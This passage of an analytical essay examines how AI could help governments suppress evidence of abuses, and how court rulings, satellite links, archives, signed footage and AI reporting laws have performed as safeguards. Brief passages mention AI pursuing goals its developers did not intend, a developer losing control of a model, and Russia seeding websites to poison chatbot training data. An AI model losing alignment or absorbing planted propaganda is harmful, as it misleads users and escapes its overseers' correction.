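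The state may then ignore feedback as well as silence it. Footage of abuses in Tanzania reached the world, but a year later the authorities had arrested nobody for them. Rulers would also have less reason to let a partly free press expose corruption, because AI revenue, like oil revenue, would make the losses matter less. But a ruler whom protests cannot hurt has less reason to censor them. A fall in takedowns and shutdowns could therefore mean either that citizens had become freer or that their complaints no longer mattered.

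Oil states are the closest existing parallel, but writers sometimes overstate it. *Position* (2026), a separate paper that proposes taxing AI use, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend heavily on their citizens without letting them choose their rulers. The parallel therefore supports a narrower claim, that a state with such income can look after its citizens without answering to them. Norway was a democracy before it became rich from oil and remained one afterward, so institutions that exist before the money arrives may survive it.

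In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson objects that income from AI would still go to the people who own it, and that governments could tax and redistribute it. He also doubts that national leaders and heads of AI companies would lose control unless AI were misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its developers did not intend. He thinks power is far more likely to end up with a small group of people.

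That outcome would still be very bad for accountability, because others might be unable to correct or remove the small group. Taxing and sharing the income also leaves people dependent on the state that pays them. A worker who loses her savings can still earn wages, but someone who lives on a state payment has nothing to fall back on if officials stop it. Her vote would still count, though. Politicians in many democracies court retired people, who do not work, because they turn out at elections.

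Davidson also argues that a gradual process gives people time to understand the problem and respond. This is probably his best point against treating the problem as urgent, but it assumes that people can still find out what is happening and make somebody act, and suppression undermines both abilities. A comment on the online version of *Gradual Disempowerment* asks for more concrete scenarios and empirical claims. That seems fair, because the evidence still comes mostly from oil states.

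### Censorship that weakens the censor's software

Some researchers think that repression limits what AI can do for a ruler. A classifier learns from labelled examples which posts to remove, and frightened people write fewer such posts. If one post in 100 is politically sensitive, a sample of a million posts contains 10,000 examples. If fear cuts the share to one in 10,000, the same sample contains 100, and the censor needs 100 million posts to collect 10,000.

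Yang and Roberts (2023) point out in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that data from democracies can fill part of this gap, so open societies may be helping to train tools of repression. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang finds that censorship software becomes less accurate as repression increases. It loses the most accuracy in a crisis, when people suddenly say things that were not in its training data. He also finds that collecting more data does not easily solve the problem.

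Foreign data has limits too, because people inside China write in coded puns and allusions that rarely appear in posts on X. Law, a former Hong Kong legislator now active in the democracy movement, therefore advises Chinese people on Western platforms to write plainly, so that they don't give censors examples to learn from. He also points to the protesters who used blank sheets of paper as a slogan during the Covid lockdowns, which no filter could have learned to recognize in advance.

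But software can now detect several forms of evasion. Batke and Edelson report that in 2015, posts that used homophones stayed online three times longer than similar posts. By 2021, Baidu and Tencent were checking for homophones, which largely ended the advantage. Language models also need fewer labelled examples, because a censor can describe in ordinary words what to look for. Xiao Qiang, a Berkeley researcher quoted by Global Voices, expects them to make censorship more efficient and more fine-grained.

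A censor may not need great accuracy. In *AI-tocracy*, Cao, Li and Yue (2025) tested an automated system sold by a leading Chinese internet company and found that its decisions differed notably from those of human censors. It was strongest at profiling users and sorting information on a large scale. Such a system could miss a particular joke about Xi and still identify the people who often make such jokes. The data problem therefore seems most likely to help people in the first hours of an unexpected event, before censors have written new instructions.

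### Bad advice and unstable control

Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, argue that AI could also deepen a ruler's mistakes. In a democracy, people harmed by biased software can expose the bias by complaining, suing or protesting, but the leaders of an autocracy may never hear of it. If local officials have hidden unrest for years, a model trained on their reports may rate the provinces where people are most afraid as the calmest. The ruler then faces a new form of the dictator's dilemma, because the flattering reports appear to have statistical support.

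*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* models a similar spiral without AI. Repression makes a ruler safer for now but gives him more to lose if he falls from power. He therefore values loyalty over competence in his subordinates, which makes bad decisions more likely. AI might ease this problem, since a ruler may trust a capable adviser more if it cannot replace him, but its advice would still depend on what frightened people were willing to report.

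Software that scores people or posts creates another difficulty, because officials have to choose the score at which to act. A low threshold catches more opponents but also catches and angers more harmless people, while a high one lets more opponents through. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* argues that governments swing between the two. Its main example is China's Covid health codes, which controlled people's movements through a green, yellow or red status on their phones. In 2022, local officials in Henan reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. After nationwide demonstrations that November, the government abruptly lifted many restrictions.

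The health codes may have added to public anger, but the lockdowns they enforced were probably the main cause. Beraja and colleagues provide better evidence in the other direction, finding that Chinese police purchases of facial recognition reduced later unrest. An insecure ruler is also not necessarily an accountable one. China's famine of 1958 to 1961 shows how many people can die from a misinformed government's mistakes without that government losing power.

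### What documenters gain

The people who document abuses can use the same technology. Gohdes's text classifier for the Syrian killings was an early example. Roberts told Truex that language models can help people check information for themselves, and that activists, like governments, have adapted to every earlier technology.

A language model could also help match lists of the dead. If one group has 7,000 names and another has 3,000, there are 21 million possible pairs, and relatives may have spelt the same Persian or Arabic name in several ways. The model could compare names, ages, towns and dates and propose likely matches for researchers to check.

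AI could also save investigators viewing time. Watching 5,000 two-minute videos takes about 167 hours. Software that picked out the 10% most likely to show a particular street or uniform would reduce this to about 17 hours, but investigators would miss any relevant clips it left out. Machine translation would let a small team read witness statements in languages that none of its members know.

These tools help only with evidence that was recorded and published. They cannot help when a witness was too frightened to film or a filter blocked a video before publication. Police can also use the same kinds of search on published footage to work out who was standing where the camera was.

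### Fabricated and falsely denied evidence

AI also makes it easy to fabricate video of events that never happened. The essay *Pathways to Collapse* notes that AI-generated clips appeared in many election campaigns in 2024 and 2025, but that the evidence on whether they reliably change results is mixed. The greater danger to accountability may be that governments can use the existence of fakes to discredit genuine footage.

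Suppose 20 genuine videos of a police shooting are circulating along with one fake. A viewer who cannot tell them apart can reasonably think each is about 95% likely to be real. If the police anonymously release 80 more fakes, that figure falls to about 20%. The police can do this without removing any videos or persuading anyone that the shooting never happened. They can also expose a few of their own fakes to embarrass the people who shared them.

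Officials may not need fakes to cast doubt on real footage. Tanzania's health ministry called the Mwananyamala morgue video false, and CNN had to investigate to answer the claim. Pan told Truex that social media users already respond to posts with comments such as "Is this AI? Definitely AI." A false denial only has to last until officials certify an election or a foreign government loses interest, and investigators may need weeks to disprove it.

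Several independent recordings are much harder to dismiss than one. ABC News checked videos by five bystanders to the killing of Alex Pretti, and a forger would have needed five clips that matched each other and the street where it happened. Better software may soon make that possible, but it would be harder to invent five people whom reporters could meet and question. An isolated witness with one video, perhaps in a village where nobody else had a phone, lacks this protection against being dismissed.

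Many people will ask a chatbot whether a video is real. Roberts observes that a few AI models now supply information to very many people, as a few television channels once did, and that this makes information easier to control. By the logic of Besley and Prat's model, a few sources are also cheaper for a government to capture than many.

In August 2025, after police beat people protesting over a filmed case of teenage bullying, Chinese platforms deleted the videos and Weibo blocked searches about the case. The China Media Project describes AI chatbots as a less visible form of control that was taking shape at the same time. Governments can also try to influence chatbots they do not control. Roberts says Russia has put many websites online to try to get their content into the text developers use to train their models.

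## How court rulings, satellite links and archives have performed as safeguards

People have tried to keep accountability channels open by suing governments, hiding satellite terminals and copying videos before platforms delete them. Four questions help in judging these safeguards:

1. Did officials, police and companies obey it?
2. Did it work while the information could still affect a decision?
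3. Did it prevent a repeat?
4. Would it still work if software did most of the suppressing?

### Judgments that come after the network is back

In September 2017, during protests against President Faure Gnassingbé, Togo's government twice cut off the internet for days at a time. Seven Togolese organisations and a journalist sued at the Court of Justice of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), which hears human rights complaints against the bloc's members. On 25 June 2020 the judges found that the government had violated the plaintiffs' freedom of expression. According to Media Defence's *Landmark Judgment*, they also ordered Togo to pass laws protecting that freedom and not to shut down the internet again. Access Now's *Internet shutdowns in Togo illegal* (2020) gives the compensation as two million CFA francs (about €3,050), which is too little to deter any government.

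Protests broke out in Togo again on 26 June 2025, five years and a day after the judgment. In *Togo blocked Facebook, Telegram, Signal, YouTube, and DuckDuckGo amid protests*, Xynou and Yachmeneva (2025) used OONI measurements to show that at least three networks were blocking platforms. The Media Foundation for West Africa argues in *Togo internet disruptions amid post protest repression* that the disruptions flouted the ruling. Blocking some services would be hard to reconcile with the order to protect freedom of expression, even if the government could argue that it falls short of shutting down the internet.

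The ECOWAS Court also ruled against Guinea, which had cut internet access in March and October 2020, around a referendum and a presidential election. Guinea filed no defence, so the plaintiffs asked for a default judgment, according to Media Defence's *ECOWAS Court condemns internet shutdown in Guinea*. Rosson and Anthonio list two more shutdowns in Guinea in 2025. ECOWAS judgments bind member states, but the court cannot enforce them, so, as with the right to film American police, judges have recognised a right that they can do little to protect.

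On 14 May 2025 the ECOWAS Court of Justice found that Senegal's shutdowns of June and July 2023 had violated freedom of expression, access to information and the right to work (*ECOWAS Court Finds Senegal in Violation of Freedom of Expression*). An association of internet users and its president, the IT consultant Ndiaga Gueye, brought the case. Olatayo, in *A Review of L'Association des Utilisateurs des Technologies de l'Information*, reads the judgment as treating connectivity as a condition for exercising other rights. The finding on work could help later plaintiffs claim income lost in a shutdown, which might total more than the €3,050 awarded in the Togo case.

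The judgment came almost two years after the shutdowns. By then Senegal had cut access again, in February 2024, after the authorities postponed a presidential election, as CPJ pointed out when it welcomed the lawsuit. Rosson and Anthonio list no Senegalese shutdown in 2025, but the ruling may not be the reason. The main protesters in 2023 were opposition supporters, and the opposition won the postponed election in March 2024, so the new government had less need to silence them.

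African Union election observers acted much faster in Tanzania, issuing a critical preliminary statement on 5 November 2025, a week after the vote. Rosson and Anthonio describe it as the first time that observers explicitly recognised how a shutdown affects election monitoring. But observers cannot issue binding orders, and officials had already declared the winner. Tanzanian rights groups sued over the blackout in December.

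### Orders that come before the next shutdown

Seven Kenyan organisations, including the Law Society of Kenya and the journalists' union (CIPESA, 2025), sued over four earlier shutdowns and asked the court to prevent further ones. In May 2025 the High Court issued an interim order. Walter (2025), in *Court blocks government, mobile operators from shutting down internet*, reports that the order barred the communications regulator and operators such as Safaricom and Airtel from any shutdown or throttling until the court decides the case.

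The Kenyan government doesn't seem to have fully obeyed the order. Rosson and Anthonio recorded three shutdowns in Kenya in 2025 and list it among the countries where people lost internet access during violent police crackdowns on protests. The deadliest Kenyan protests that year were in June and July, so at least one of the shutdowns probably came after the order. The case was still pending when they published in March 2026.

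Mwananchi's *GenZ uprising* reports that Justice Bahati Mwamuye also ordered the government and internet providers to preserve all their documents and correspondence about the earlier shutdowns. This part of the order may turn out to matter more, because a letter from a ministry to an operator can show who wanted a network down, while instruments can only show that it went down.

In a separate case in July 2026, the High Court struck down part of a cybercrime law. ARTICLE 19's *Court Strikes Down Unconstitutional Provisions of Kenya's Cybercrimes Amendment Act* (2026) reports that the section had let a state committee disable access to websites and applications. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) adds that the committee had not needed a court's approval. The judgment gives internet providers that want to resist such requests a legal reason to refuse, but it does nothing about providers that would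 rather stay on good terms with the government.

### India's duty to publish shutdown orders

India's Supreme Court tried to make internet shutdowns easier to challenge by requiring officials to disclose them. Anuradha Bhasin, editor of the Kashmir Times, sued over the shutdown that began in Jammu and Kashmir in August 2019. In *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India* (January 2020), the court held that officials must publish every order suspending the internet, that orders must be proportionate and cannot be indefinite, and that judges may review them. The court did not lift the Kashmir shutdown.

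Publishing shutdown orders can be a quick safeguard when officials comply. In 2022 West Bengal shut down the internet to prevent cheating in school examinations. *Curtains over Connectivity* (Maheshwari and Daka, 2024) reports that the state published its order and its review committee's findings only after a petitioner named Biradar sued. Once the High Court could read them, it found the shutdown disproportionate and suspended it.

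Of the 18 Indian states that shut down the internet between 2020 and 2022, 11 did not publish their orders as required. People can file a freedom-of-information request for an order, but officials have up to 30 days to answer. Nearly all shutdowns end sooner than that, so an official who takes the full 30 days will usually answer after the network is back.

Rules issued in 2024 formally required publication of suspension orders and limited any suspension to 15 days. Yet SFLC.in's *Assessing Legality of Internet Shutdown Orders in India under the Telecom Act* found state orders that still cited the superseded law, and orders in Assam that applied "until further orders". The Supreme Court has been reluctant to enforce its own ruling. Scroll's *Supreme Court dismisses plea seeking enforcement of guidelines on internet shutdowns* reports that the court dismissed a plea from the Foundation for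 Media Professionals, which had listed seven states that were not proactively publishing their orders.

On 20 July 2026, mobile internet went down in central Delhi during a march on parliament and returned at around 6 p.m. The Wire's *Telecom Companies Confirm Delhi Internet Shutdown Order, Government Yet to Publish It* (2026) reports that officials at two large telecom companies confirmed receiving a government shutdown order. The government has not published the order, and the public does not know which authority issued it. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group, called an unpublished order "an unaccountable order" because nobody can challenge it in court.

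India accounts for 920 of the 2,102 shutdowns that Access Now's coalition has recorded worldwide since 2016, or about 44%. Its total fell in 2025, but the drop is hard to credit to the court ruling, which came five years earlier and which most states ignored.

The duty would do even less against automated suppression, because it applies to orders that suspend a telecommunications service. A platform can filter out one video, or hide a post from everyone except its author, without suspending any service or issuing an order that could be published.

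### Bangladesh's ban

Bangladesh went further and prohibited shutdowns altogether. Its previous government cut off the internet in July 2024 while security forces were killing hundreds of protesters, and fell the following month. BSS (2025), the state news agency, reported that on 24 December 2025 the interim government approved a ban on shutting down internet or telecommunication services "under any circumstances". Bangladesh Government Press' *Extraordinary Gazette of February 2026* (2026) lists the ordinance under 5 February.

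An ordinance needs parliament's approval to last. The newly elected parliament passed the telecommunications amendment bill by voice vote on 9 April 2026, unopposed and without changes to its clauses, according to Digibangla Tech's *Telecom Amendment Bill 2026 Passed by Voice Vote* (2026). That account does not mention the ban, but the unamended bill very likely still contained it, so the ban is probably now law.

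The ban has supporters besides human rights groups. The Financial Express' *Bangladesh's telecom overhaul faces acid test* notes that past blackouts cost businesses heavily and shook investors' confidence. Repealing the ban would therefore annoy employers as well as activists. But the only real test is a crisis in which ministers want to cut the network, and none has yet occurred under the new law. The reforms offer less protection against selective suppression. Global Network Initiative's *GNI Statement on Digital Policy Reforms in Bangladesh* credits the interim government with curbing shutdowns but calls its wider package of digital laws a missed opportunity.

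### The International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries people for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression, and unlike human rights courts, it can imprison those it convicts. On 3 December 2025 its prosecutor's office published a policy on crimes that people commit or facilitate through digital means. The policy sets out how the prosecutor interprets the court's founding treaty, and judges may interpret it differently. Rosson and Anthonio therefore overstate its legal weight when they write that, with this policy, the court formally recognised a link between shutdowns and crimes against humanity.

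The idea has a precedent. In 2011, when the ICC was considering attacks on Libyan protesters, its judges treated cuts to communications as evidence of a state policy, according to Access Now's *Shutdowns and ICL Legal Explainer* (2024). Prosecutors can use a shutdown to show that killings were organised, since a local commander who loses control of his men cannot usually switch off a country's internet. This does not require them to show that the blackout killed anyone, which the statistical studies cannot establish.

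The policy may also affect companies, although the court can try only people. According to the ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *International Criminal Court explains how it will investigate and prosecute* (2025), the office may tell a company or its staff of their alleged involvement in a crime and warn them of the legal risks. A telecommunications executive who receives a shutdown order might fear such a warning, but refusing the order could put the executive's staff in danger.

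Just Security's *Securing Justice for Cyber-Enabled International Crimes* warns that international prosecutions are slow and expensive, and that investigators struggle to connect a digital act to a particular person. Jurisdiction is another obstacle, since Iran and India, unlike Tanzania and Uganda, are not members of the International Criminal Court. According to the American Society of International Law, the policy does recognise the need to understand how autonomous AI systems affect responsibility.

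### Satellite terminals and messages between phones

Witnesses who cannot wait for a court ruling can send footage abroad through satellite terminals such as Starlink's, and this takes few terminals. A two-minute phone video of about 100 megabytes takes 80 seconds to send at 10 megabits a second, so one terminal running day and night could send about 1,080 a day. If jamming cut its speed by 95%, it could still send 54. One terminal might therefore be enough to get footage of a city's worst hour to foreign journalists, though restoring normal internet use across the city would take many thousands.

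Authorities in several countries have responded to satellite internet by shutting it down, confiscating terminals or criminalising their use. Eight of the 14 satellite shutdowns that Access Now's coalition recorded in 2025 were in Myanmar. After its war with Israel in June 2025, Iran criminalised buying, selling, importing or using unauthorised terminals. Offenders face prison, and possibly the death penalty if a court decides that they intended to act against the regime. In Yemen, the Houthi authorities told residents to surrender their equipment and then confiscated it. Access Now's partners report that Tanzanian officials added satellite internet to their shutdown order in October 2025.

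Government opponents have also cut satellite access. Resistance forces in Myanmar said they did so to stop information about the junta's airstrikes from leaking. Whatever the reason for a cutoff, civilians lose a connection they could use to send out videos of atrocities.

Satellite internet also depends heavily on one company. In October 2025 SpaceX, which runs Starlink, said it had disabled more than 2,500 terminals near suspected scam centres in Myanmar. Few people would object to that use of its power to cut off service. But in Besley and Prat's model, a channel is easier to capture when it has only a handful of operators. By that logic, a channel with a single foreign operator would be easier still to capture, at least for a government with influence over that company.

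Phones can also pass messages directly to one another. Apps such as Briar use Bluetooth or Wi-Fi, and some apps relay messages from phone to phone until they reach the recipient. This works well for short texts in a crowd but is much less suited to video. If each phone reaches 30 metres, a file crossing three kilometres needs at least 100 hops. At one megabit a second, a 100-megabyte video takes about 13 minutes per hop, or about 22 hours in all, which is longer than it would take to carry the phone there on foot. Every phone also has to stay in range of the next one throughout.

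These apps can also expose the people who use them. In 2020 researchers at Royal Holloway, University of London, found that attackers could read messages and track users on Bridgefy, an app promoted for use at protests. There is little evidence on how much footage has left a blackout through such apps. An activist in Venezuela told Access Now about preparing data backups, VPNs, spare batteries and walkie-talkies, but said that "no one can be fully prepared".

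Police can counter the same tools by searching phones. Officials in Kashmir banned unauthorised VPNs in 2025, and around 800 people were arrested after phone searches for banned apps, according to The Wire (2026). Software that scans a phone's list of apps could make such searches much faster, so police might search everyone at a checkpoint instead of only those who look suspicious.

### Measurement as proof

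A plaintiff who sues over a shutdown has to prove that it happened and that the government was responsible. Independent measurement has become good at showing that a shutdown happened. Togo's government had made no official statement about the disruptions of June 2025, but OONI's data showed which networks were blocking which services. IODA expanded its system in 2025 to detect large-scale throttling. Cloudflare added a tool that lets campaigners compare traffic between countries and networks without writing code.

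The measurements arrive within hours, faster than any court can respond, and make it risky for a government to deny that anything happened. But they don't show who gave the order. Courts need documents like those the Kenyan judge told operators to keep, or staff willing to talk, as in Delhi, to establish that.

These instruments would detect little if platforms removed content automatically. A country whose platforms silently filtered out every video of a shooting would still have normal traffic, working apps and stable routes. To detect the filtering, researchers would have to submit their own test posts, as King and colleagues did in China.

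### Copying the video before it disappears

The Syrian Archive began copying publicly posted footage of the war in 2014. It belongs to Mnemonic, an organisation in Berlin that runs similar archives for Yemen, Sudan and Ukraine. For a copy to be useful in court, the archive has to show that nobody has altered it. The usual method has four steps:

1. The archive downloads the video and notes the address, the account and the time.
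2. It runs the file through a formula that produces a short string of characters, called a hash. Changing a single pixel produces a different hash.
3. It publishes the hash, or has an independent service record it with the date.
4. Years later, anyone can run the formula on the archive's copy. If the hash matches, the file existed on that date and nobody has changed it since.

A matching hash doesn't show that the video is genuine. Somebody could have staged the scene, or uploaded old footage under a new caption, before the archive copied it. Investigators still have to compare buildings, shadows and sounds, as CNN did in Arusha. The Berkeley Protocol, which OHCHR and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, first issued in 2020, sets out how to collect, store and verify such material so that a court can follow each step. Judges can still reject evidence gathered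 under the protocol, but lawyers will find that evidence harder to attack.

An archive has to copy a video before the platform removes it. If it checks each account once a day and videos go up at random times, an average of 12 hours will pass between a video's posting and the next check.

| How long the video stays up | Chance of a copy, checking daily | Chance of a copy, checking every 10 minutes |
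|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 50% | 100% |
| 10 minutes | 0.7% | 100% |
| 1 minute | 0.07% | 10% |
| Blocked before publication | 0% | 0% |

Archivists can respond to faster deletion by checking more often, though this takes more servers and leads to disputes with platforms that limit automated downloading. Checking more often does not help when a filter blocks a file before publication. The witness then has to send the file directly to the archive, so she has to know the archive exists and have an internet connection.

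### Footage that carries its own proof

Some apps try to authenticate a recording when the witness makes it. The International Bar Association's eyeWitness to Atrocities app records the time, the location, and nearby phone masts and Wi-Fi networks with each picture, then hashes the file and sends it to a secure server. In 2018 a military court in eastern Congo accepted photographs from the app as evidence when it convicted two militia commanders. Camera and software companies have developed a standard called C2PA, which attaches a digital signature and a record of later edits to a file.

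Signatures would help against officials who dismiss genuine footage as AI-generated, but they work less well during a blackout. A phone's own clock can be wrong or altered, so the strongest proof of time comes from an outside service, which the phone cannot reach while the network is down. After Tanzania's shutdown of more than five days, an outside timestamp would have proved only that a video of 29 October existed by 3 or 4 November. That would rule out a forgery made later in response to a news report, but a forger would still have had several days to make one.

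A signature may also identify the person who filmed. A file that records the exact place, minute and device is excellent evidence, and police could use the same details to trace that person. The eyeWitness app reduces this danger by keeping the detailed file on its own server, but an officer who stops the witness could still find the app on her phone.

Most people who film a shooting will use whatever camera opens first. If courts, newspapers or platforms come to expect digitally signed footage, they may doubt footage without a signature, leaving witnesses with an old phone and no special app worse off than before.

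### A conviction in Stockholm

In May 2012 rebels in Syria's Idlib province shot seven captured government soldiers, and one of the rebels filmed it. The New York Times published the video in 2013 after a former member of the group brought it out of the country. Haisam Omar Sakhanh, one of the gunmen, had by then moved to Sweden. He told the Stockholm District Court that he had been carrying out a lawful death sentence. Prosecutors used online footage to show that the rebels had killed the soldiers within about two days of capturing them, and the court found that this left no time for a fair trial. In February 2017 it sentenced him to life in prison.

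Without the video there would probably have been no case. It showed his face and the killing, and other dated clips disproved his main defence. But the verdict came nearly five years after the shooting, so the footage brought no accountability while the group was still operating in Idlib.

The value of footage as evidence also depends on who filmed it. Finland, Sweden, the Netherlands and Germany have all prosecuted fighters from Iraq or Syria for outrages on personal dignity, such as posing with mutilated bodies. According to Just Security, each prosecution relied on footage from phones or social media. The perpetrators or their comrades had made these recordings because they were proud of what they had done. Police who fire on protesters rarely film themselves for publication, and their victims' footage tends to show uniforms at a distance. The fighters had also travelled to countries that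 were willing to try them. An officer in Dar es Salaam who stays at home does not face that risk as long as his own government declines to prosecute.

### Reporting duties on AI developers

Whether a chatbot refuses to help with repression depends on how its developer chooses to train it. Legislators in California and New York have started to impose legal duties on developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline.

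These deadlines are far shorter than the years the ECOWAS Court took, but both laws are largely untested, and neither was written to address suppression. SB 53's critical incidents include harm from a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident to which a model contributed. They also include a developer losing control of a model that then injures someone. If moderation software deleted every video of a massacre, the company would probably have nothing to report, because the software would not have caused the deaths.

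The whistleblower rules have similar limits. SB 53 prohibits retaliation against employees who disclose a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act, and large developers must offer an anonymous way to report concerns internally. But the protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who maintains a content filter and notices that it has begun removing footage of police shootings would probably not be covered. General California law would protect her if she reasonably believed that the company was breaking the law, but deleting the footage may be legal.

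The public will also learn little from the incident reports, because California exempts them from its public records law and plans to publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. This secrecy may be sensible for a report about stolen model weights, but it weakens accountability, because only officials see the full reports and they may not act on them.

Even so, the laws contain provisions that legislators could adapt. If automation cuts the number of censors from 10,000 to 50, protecting each one who remains matters much more than it did before. A law could extend whistleblower protection to them and require companies to report, within days, any government demand that changes what their filters remove.

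### The safeguards compared

| Safeguard | Obeyed? | In time? | Prevented a repeat? | Under automated suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECOWAS judgments | Not in Togo, it seems | No, about two years or more | Not in Togo or Guinea, unclear in Senegal | Weak, since plaintiffs need a visible act to challenge |
| Kenya's interim order | Apparently not in full | Yes, in force before the June protests | Probably not | Covers networks and platforms, not single posts |
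| India's duty to publish | Often ignored | Occasionally, as in West Bengal | No | Does not reach filters inside platforms |
| Bangladesh's ban | Untested | Untested | Untested | Does not stop selective removal |
| ICC prosecutor's policy | Untested | No, trials take years | Untested | Could reach individuals, if investigators can identify them |
| Satellite terminals | Governments seize, ban and jam them | Yes, where one stays hidden | No | Bypass national filters, but not a platform's own |
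| Phone-to-phone messages | Police can search for the apps | Yes for nearby texts, rarely for video | No | Escape platform filters, with a small audience |
| Independent measurement | Does not depend on obedience | Yes, within hours | No | Mostly blind to removed posts |
| Archives and signed footage | Does not depend on obedience | Too late for the news, in time for some trials | No clear evidence | Work only if a copy gets out first |
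| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Too early to tell | Deadlines of days | Too early to tell | Written for catastrophes, not deleted evidence |
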